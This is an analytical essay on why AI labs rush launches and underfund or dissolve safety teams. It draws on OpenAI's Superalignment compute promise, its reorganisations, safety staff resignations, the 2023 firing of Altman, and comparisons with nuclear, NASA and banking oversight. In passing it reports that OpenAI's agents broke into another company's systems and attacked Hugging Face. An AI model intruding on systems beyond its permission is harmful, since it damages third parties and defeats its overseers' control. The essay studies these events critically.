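Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won the public's attention. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage, though nobody in 2022 knew how large the market would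 be.

The delays of 2026 do not fit the pattern in these examples, which suggest that labs wait when no rival is close. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, although each had a strong competitor. The difference seems to be that the harm had become immediate too. By August, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI's leaders could picture a second incident as easily as a rival's launch. Managers who weigh consequences would also move dates when the danger rises.

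If this is right, labs are more likely to delay a release over a danger that has recently embarrassed them than over one that builds up slowly. Cyberattacks make headlines within days, whereas a user's growing dependence on a chatbot may go unnoticed for months.

Murati had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams asked, but she did not delay GPT-4o. Her job and the request were much the same as before. This time, however, Google's conference was a day after the launch. The conference seems to be why she went ahead, although the dates and details of the earlier delays are not public.

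### Taking the date out of the product team's hands

The people who approved Bard came from Google's product, research and business sides. At OpenAI, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, Altman wanted o1 launched quickly and had the authority to overrule those who objected. One remedy is to give the power to move a launch date to someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the launch.

OpenAI has part of such an arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, says that OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" can halt a release. There is no public record of the committee stopping a launch. It may have been satisfied every time, or its members may find it awkward to intervene in the last week before a launch.

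Safety staff could intervene more easily if they were involved earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that when OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint argued that the merger moved safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. Both could be right, because safety staff can join a project earlier and still report to someone who wants it finished.

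An independent gatekeeper may also be too cautious, because it gets blamed for a bad launch but gets no credit for a good one. Before the code red, some Google engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbot, told Bloomberg he saw some positive changes coming from OpenAI's competition. A lab could limit excessive caution by requiring the gatekeeper to decide within a set time and give reasons.

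Another remedy is a minimum testing period, for example four weeks between the final version of a model and its release. Under that rule, OpenAI could have launched GPT-4o on 13 May only if it had finished the model by mid-April, and nobody would have had to plead with Murati. Four weeks is arbitrary, and would be too long for a small fix and perhaps too short for a new kind of model. Staff could also begin the period with a near-final version and keep changing it, so any substantial change would have to restart the four weeks.

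A lab might give up less if it announces a product first and releases it later. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice feature in May 2024 but held it back until the autumn for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company got its publicity the day before Google's conference and still had time to test the feature. Google also announced Bard weeks before releasing it to the public, but the announcement itself went wrong, so labs also have to check their demonstrations.

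### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

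New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same revenue threshold. It will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

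None of the three laws sets a minimum testing period. New York's legislature came closer in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It later agreed with the governor on amendments that removed the ban.

SB 53 does affect timing in one way, by requiring a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day of release. OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o nearly three months after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual safety document. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but it was still missing a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Delays like these would now risk a fine in California.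 But a company that tested for only a week could still comply by reporting that honestly.

The duty to follow a published framework could do more. If a lab wrote a four-week testing period into its framework, cutting the period short because of a rival's conference would violate SB 53. The lab could shorten the period in the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. However, the duty also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the framework's commitments vague.

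The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is a millionth of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, while Alphabet's shareholders lost $100 billion on the day of Bard's mistake. A fine that size is unlikely to deter executives who want to launch before a rival. Illinois's auditors may worry them more, if the auditors can compare the dates on a lab's test reports with its launch date.

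## Immediate interests and the treatment of safety teams

Outsiders can tell when a company keeps to a public launch date despite its testers' objections, but research budgets are usually private, and a lab can shrink one for years without announcing it. In 2023, however, OpenAI publicly promised a new safety team a fixed share of its computing power. That team's history is the best available test of whether short-term interest explains why labs create safety teams and later deny them resources, merge them or dissolve them.

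### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and admitted it had no way of controlling one. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

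Leike explained the figure that month in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could keep training leading models. "Secured" covered chips the company had ordered as well as those it already had.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was ambiguous. The announcement's opening lines put no time limit on the 20%, but later lines spread it over four years and assigned it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

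These readings differ greatly. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team lasted about ten months.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 17 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1 |

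By the time OpenAI dissolved the team, it owed about twenty times as much on the most generous reading as on the least generous.

The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute while OpenAI's total was growing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later reported that the company's computing capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If it kept tripling, a team whose fixed allotment was 20% of the total in the first year would have had less than 1% in the fourth. The true shares would have been somewhat higher, because the promise included chips that had not yet arrived.

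### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave the team an ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The company routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

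Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Under the least generous reading of the promise, that would have been on schedule. The four years run until July 2027, and other teams' work might count towards the total, so OpenAI could argue that it has not broken the promise yet. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and it is not clear which reading, if any, its managers had in mind.

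In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after this, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the trouble dated from the beginning, though it could still have worsened later. If the five are right, the attempt to remove Altman had the unanticipated consequence of weakening the safety research Sutskever had been leading.

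Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They planned to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

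More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, said that about 30 employees had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought those leaving were giving up one by one. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

### Why Superalignment ran short

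Ignorance partly explains why the promise was vague. Leike told Filan that nobody really knew how much compute the team would need, and that it might be much less than 20% or much more. But ignorance does not explain the refusals, because the team told managers what it needed each time it asked.

What Merton would call an error of execution is more plausible. Nobody seems to have written the public promise into the quarterly budget, so managers may have treated Superalignment as just another team requesting scarce chips.

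Immediate interest can explain why OpenAI both founded the Superalignment team and gave it too little computing power. Announcing the team immediately helped OpenAI recruit researchers and show critics that it took the danger seriously. Most of the chips would have to be provided later, quarter by quarter. A chip assigned to a product would soon help earn money, while one assigned to Superalignment might contribute to a useful result in several years. Refusing any one of the team's requests for chips would not have looked like abandoning the team.

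OpenAI's leaders had heard the opposing argument, which makes this explanation harder to accept. Fortune (2025) quotes Leike's statement that he had disagreed with them about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before he resigned. Merton's third cause applies only when people don't think about later consequences, and it is hard to believe that managers who kept refusing a research team's requests never thought about how this would affect its research. The slower research therefore looks like an outcome they foresaw and accepted. The departures are more likely to have been unanticipated, since nothing published shows that anyone warned the leaders how many people would leave.

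They may also have stopped believing that the work was worth the compute. An article in *Lawfare* raised the possibility that people inside OpenAI had solved the problem, or had concluded that the company would never build a system smart enough to threaten the world, in which case closing the team would have been an ordinary business decision. Altman later told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, which suggests a difference in outlook. But when OpenAI closed the team, he and Brockman said that safety work had to grow, and nobody announced that the problem no longer existed.

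The most useful missing evidence is OpenAI's list of requests for extra compute. If the company refused product teams about as often as it refused Superalignment, it was short of chips. If it approved most of the product teams' requests, managers were choosing products over Superalignment's research, and their written reasons might show whether they had discussed the downsides. It would also help to know whether the team used all the compute it received, because Leike said in July 2023 that his team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend 20% wisely.

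### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that he had done much of what he set out to do and had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she had seen no opening elsewhere in the company to do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

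Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the next change, in February 2026. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated goal of making AGI benefit everyone. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but seven people promoting the company's mission were a poor replacement for about 25 doing technical research.

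The Next Web's article describes how OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the research chief, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

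The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

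The two sides agree about most of the arrangement. Separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these leaders, and another for AI systems that improve themselves, all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture, though Jain presumably does. A shared budget, regular meetings or a joint assessment of each new model would be good evidence that Preparedness is still a team.

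Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down. Frequent changes of leader can weaken a team even if nobody disbands it, because each new head has to learn the work and win the trust of the people who approve launches.

### Similar changes at Google, Meta and xAI

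Other companies besides OpenAI have broken up such teams. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, roughly two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI team into the group building generative AI. Google split up its own Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai had led, in January 2024. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had left xAI's already small safety team shortly before the company's chatbot, Grok, began producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. Nothing published shows that their departure caused the problem.

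Meta's first change came two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot race cannot explain it. Meta was cutting costs, which is a different short-term interest. The Meta and Google teams mostly reviewed products that were in use or close to launch, whereas Superalignment worked on systems that did not exist yet. A month after Google split up its team, Google DeepMind set up a larger organisation for AI safety and alignment, including a new group on AGI. Counting only disbanded teams therefore exaggerates the decline.

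### Safety staff inside research or outside it

Chen argued that safety staff should work alongside the people who build new models, so they can influence important decisions from the start instead of inspecting a finished product. A research team can change a model's training in March far more easily than it can repair the model the week before a June launch. Leike had made a similar point in 2023, when he told Filan that working closely with OpenAI's other teams would show whether his team's methods were useful on real models.

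Critics reply that a safety team under a research leader is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Leike also accepted part of this, telling Filan that Superalignment was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was not independent of the company, and that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe.

Whether a separate safety team or one inside research gets more problems fixed depends on what managers do with the findings. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws. A separate team that sees the model shortly before launch finds six and can hold the launch until researchers fix them all. A team inside research works on the model from the beginning and finds nine, but its managers decide which to fix. The team inside research gets more flaws fixed only if managers agree to fix at least seven. They will probably agree to easy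 repairs, especially early on. They are most likely to refuse repairs that would delay the launch, and some of those flaws may be the dangerous ones.

Evidence from OpenAI supports both sides. In August 2026, soon after the reorganisation, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, so a lab can still accept a costly delay after placing its safety staff under a research leader. But the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and concerned OpenAI's own security as much as a product.

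If the new arrangement fails, ignorance would be a weak excuse, because critics have already described how it could fail. OpenAI's leaders may still be making an error of inference if they expect early involvement to make up for lost independence and it does not. Or they may be accepting less independence in exchange for better models, which would make a later failure a permitted outcome. Constantin's article describes the changes to Preparedness as streamlining before a stock market listing. If that was the main reason and nobody discussed how the changes would affect safety, immediate interest would be the better explanation.

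Internal records could distinguish between these explanations. The memos proposing the reorganisation would show whether anybody raised the loss of independence and what answer they got. Records of launches before and after July 2026 would show how early safety staff first saw each model, how often they asked for a delay and how often they were overruled. Fewer requests for delay would be hard to interpret, since staff might have solved the problems earlier or stopped bothering to ask.

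### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had trained models but not worked on a safety team. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

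Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This was his personal view, which may differ from the company's. Still, because the person in charge of much of Anthropic's safety research has publicly said that it is behind, it would be difficult to blame ignorance if that research turns out to be too small.

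David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

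Robinson argues that OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's leaders accept failures in general even when each one surprises them. A particular accident counts as a permitted outcome only if they foresaw that kind of accident, but his argument would still make "we learned from it" a weaker defence after each failure.

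People who resign are a biased sample of staff, because satisfied employees rarely write about why they stay. Still, Coxon and Robinson described conditions they had seen for years, and both gave up well-paid jobs.

### How other hazardous industries organise safety

Robinson wants AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant. American nuclear rules require the people responsible for quality assurance to report high enough in the company to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", but no AI lab has to meet such a requirement.

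NASA's safety staff lacked this independence before both of its shuttle accidents. The commission on the Challenger accident found in 1986 that some of NASA's safety offices were supervised by the organisations they were supposed to check. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call on the night before the launch. NASA then created a safety office whose head reported to the agency's chief, but the shuttle programme still had influence over safety staff through their funding. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found that the programme still paid for much of its own safety oversight, and they recommended giving the safety organisation separate funding and direct authority.

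The US Navy has a better record with submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the USS Thresher, it began a programme called SUBSAFE, which separates the people who manage a project from those who set its technical standards and those who check the work. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme. SUBSAFE also brought stricter designs, materials and record-keeping, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the separation of roles alone.

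Boeing shows the risk of relying on safety staff who work for the company they check. The American aviation regulator let some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. These employees were close to the engineering work, as Chen wants OpenAI's safety staff to be, but they also depended on Boeing for their careers.

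BP tried to combine the two arrangements after its leased oil rig, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded in 2010. It set up a safety division with the power to intervene. The division's specialists worked inside the operating businesses but reported to the chief executive through their own head. An AI lab could do the same by having safety researchers sit with the people who train a model while someone else decides the researchers' pay.

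Some statistical evidence comes from banking. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. But cautious banks may be more likely to choose that structure, and a share price is a poor measure of the harm a company does to others. The case for independence is therefore reasonably good but not conclusive, and none of this evidence comes from a company whose product changes as quickly as an AI model.

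### Budgets, reporting lines and protection for staff

Outsiders could check a lab's promise of compute if it specified a unit, a period and the work that counts. For example, a lab could promise long-term safety research at least 5% of the computing operations it performs each quarter and have an auditor confirm the figure from usage records. Counting chip-hours would be easier but could mislead. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about three times as many operations per second as the older A100, so a lab that gave its safety researchers A100s could meet a chip-hour target with about a third of the compute that H100s would provide.

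Which work counts toward the share matters just as much. Leike told Filan that a training method his field had developed to align models had also made them much more valuable commercially, and that more than a hundred people at OpenAI were already doing that kind of work. A lab that counted all such work could meet almost any target without funding research on future dangers. A team with a fixed share might also waste compute to avoid losing it, so it should be able to lend what it doesn't need and take it back with notice.

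With such a promise, Leike could have shown by the autumn of 2023 that OpenAI was falling short. To avoid that, the company might have promised less. That would have been an improvement, because a team can't plan its work around 20% that may never come, but it can plan around 5% every quarter.

A reporting line to the board would protect the head of safety from the executives whose launches safety staff may need to delay. The board would also have to control that person's appointment, pay and budget, or the lab would repeat NASA's mistake. The directors would need to understand what the head of safety tells them. Campbell testified that she worried about this after Altman's return in 2023, because the new board members did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

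Staff who speak out still risk losing their jobs. The three safety researchers whose firing by OpenAI became public in October 2026 have accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) identifies two of them as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had led the paper asking developers to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI says it fired the researchers for a breach of trust, but outsiders cannot judge whether the firings were fair without knowing what information was involved.

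A lab has good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details of its security or of a new way to build weapons. But a researcher who thinks managers are ignoring a danger needs to be able to tell somebody outside the management chain. The lab could name an outside evaluator in advance, let any employee send it confidential safety information, and promise not to punish those who do. The evaluator would have to keep genuine secrets, and employees would know that talking to it was not grounds for dismissal.

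## Basic values and actions taken on principle

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson gave up well-paid jobs because they thought AI companies were being careless. Someone who resigns on principle may feel that staying would be wrong however much good it might do, and so may never ask what resigning will achieve. Merton's fourth cause concerns such actions. The best-known possible example at an AI lab is the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023.

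### Acting from duty

Merton wrote that acting on a basic value only superficially resembles pursuing an immediate interest. Someone pursuing an interest wants a particular result, while someone acting on a basic value may not be seeking a result, because doing one's duty is satisfying in itself. The difference shows when an action stops being useful. A manager rushing out a product to beat a rival will slow down if the rival cancels its launch, but a person who refuses to lie on principle will still refuse when a lie would help.

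Merton also thought that acting on a value can lead people to renounce it, which he called the essential paradox of social action. For example, Max Weber's Puritans worked hard and grew wealthy, and the wealth weakened their discipline. Merton thought this happens because people attend only to the part of life their value concerns. Their actions also have effects elsewhere, and those effects eventually change the value.

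Some believers saw the consequences coming. Weber quoted John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion declined wherever riches increased. Wesley told Methodists to earn and save all they could, and then to give away all they could. The founders of AI labs have also worried about what money would do to their principles and designed safeguards against it.

### The firing of Sam Altman

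In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would replace him temporarily.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, gave examples in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, adds that he told the board a safety committee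 had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved one. Toner said Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident. Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the directors' accusations of dishonesty at the 2026 trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the whole staff. On Sunday the board stood by its decision to fire Sam Altman, calling it "the only path" to defend the mission. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Murati signed first, and Ilya Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the firing.

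In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a meeting from those days (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that.

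Altman returned within days. Of the four board members who had fired him, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their seats and only Adam D'Angelo remained. Fortune (2023) reported that people considered the two new members, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, "more investor-friendly".

### What the directors expected

Toner's remark is the best evidence that the board acted on principle regardless of the results, but she made it after the firing. The board made two decisions, to fire Altman on Friday and to hold out over the weekend, which need separate explanations.

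On Friday the directors expected little trouble, and in their announcement they predicted a "seamless transition". Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the episode for OpenAI, also concluded that the directors had not anticipated destabilising the company. OpenAI never published the full report, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, dismisses the investigation as mostly fake. But this finding matches what the directors wrote before the revolt began.

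The directors therefore did not anticipate the revolt, mostly because of error. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they thought Altman would do everything he could to stop them. They may have been right, but the secrecy also kept them from finding out whether Murati would defend the decision to her staff. She had supplied most of the screenshots in a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the board, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Nolan cites a report that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. The directors seem to have taken her complaints as a promise of support, but Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind."

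The board could get other facts without tipping anyone off. Many employees were about to sell shares for a lot of money, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. A careful outsider with the board's file could have predicted that the employees and Microsoft would react strongly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not checked Murati's stories with the other people in them, because it "didn't occur" to him.

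The directors did not need unusual values to fire a chief executive they distrusted. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought any such board should refuse to accept unreliable information from its chief executive. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which someone who felt bound to act at once would not usually do.

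Values probably had more influence on whose reactions the board considered. Directors of an ordinary company would have consulted their largest investor. OpenAI's board existed to put the mission ahead of investors, and people who believe that investors should not control a decision can easily forget to predict what investors will do. Merton described this kind of narrowed attention.

By the weekend, nobody on the board could claim not to know that the firing might destroy OpenAI. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that a company lawyer warned Toner of this risk and told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign. Toner replied that even the company's destruction might fit the mission. She had evidently considered that result, so Merton's fourth cause, in its strict form, does not apply to her. If the directors held out knowing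 that OpenAI might collapse, a collapse would have been an outcome they permitted.

Toner's remark may also have been narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI and to help it instead, so the mission could outlive the company. Toner was contradicting executives who treated the mission and the company as the same thing, and she has since said that the board did not want OpenAI to fall apart. The directors also looked for a way out. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend and that Toner was the most supportive, though Marketing AI Institute notes that she disputes his account of her role. The talks failed quickly and the board gave in within days, which suggests that the directors were not thinking only of duty.

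The employees appealed to the same mission, accusing the board in their letter of having "undermined our mission and company". Sutskever said in court that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. He had also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Between Friday and Monday he changed his forecast while keeping the same mission. Deciding whether to fire a chief executive on a principle as broad as OpenAI's also requires a prediction about what will follow.

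### The case for building at the frontier

The board's plan backfired, but the directors did not give up their values, so this is not quite Weber's paradox. The belief that safety-minded people should build the most capable AI themselves is a better test of the paradox. That belief has five premises.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a particular group of careful people takes part.
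2. How dangerous it is will depend partly on who builds it.
3. Careful people can study the technology and influence its development only if they have models close to the best.
4. Such models cost so much that a lab has to attract investors and sell products.
5. The lab will still put safety first after it has done so.

Altman put the first two premises to Musk in an email in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The fourth premise came later. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital. At the 2026 trial, its lawyers played depositions from Murati and McCauley to show that leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary (The American Bazaar, 2026). McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so the premise had support on both sides of that dispute.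 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, accepted that commercial products needed the computing power Microsoft supplied, but testified that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

Anthropic's founders relied most on the third premise. In the company's 2023 statement on safety, they argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, and that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. They admitted that working on large models could also speed up dangerous technology.

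A person can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose a careful frontier lab lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points if it keeps its values and by nothing if it loses them. Suppose its presence also raises that chance by 1 point in either case, because it makes everyone hurry. Founding the lab then reduces the danger only if it has more than a 25% chance of keeping its values. If the hurry adds 3 points instead, the lab needs more than a 75% chance.

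Toner and McCauley disputed the fifth premise in *The Economist* in 2024. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (as reported in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

A 2019 episode, which Mowshowitz quotes from *The New Yorker*, shows how the pressure can work. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for a deal with Microsoft. The top demand was to keep the charter's promise to help a safer rival. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not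 remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor and may not be impartial, but the sequence he describes matches Weber's. OpenAI needed money for the computers its mission required, and the investor's terms weakened a promise meant to protect that mission.

Amodei left and founded another frontier lab instead of concluding that the fifth premise was hopeless. His choice implied that OpenAI failed because of its leader and its contracts, and that other people could do better. Defenders can point out that Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 and that rivals copied its safety policy. The 2022 decision is weak evidence, since the company had hardly any revenue to lose. Its pause on releasing new advanced models in November 2026 is much stronger evidence, because by then it had a great deal to lose. Against this, Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause development.

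The fifth premise is also hard to check from inside a lab, because its leaders are best placed to notice a change in its values, and their own values may have changed too. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and in May 2026 he estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. Like Weber's Puritans, he did not set out to get rich. He testified that he was not worried about his shares when he changed sides in 2023, which may well be true but would be hard even for him to prove.

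OpenAI's founders, like Wesley, saw the danger to their values in advance. They wrote in the charter that a late race to AGI might leave no time for safety and that they would need to guard against conflicts of interest. If those values have eroded anyway, thoughtlessness is a poor explanation. The founders' mistake, if they made one, was to expect their safeguards to work.

### OpenAI's mission statement

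American nonprofits describe their mission every year in a tax filing. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions from different years.

| Tax years | Main wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about sharing its plans |
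| 2021 | OpenAI's goal is now to "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI itself |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI adds that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
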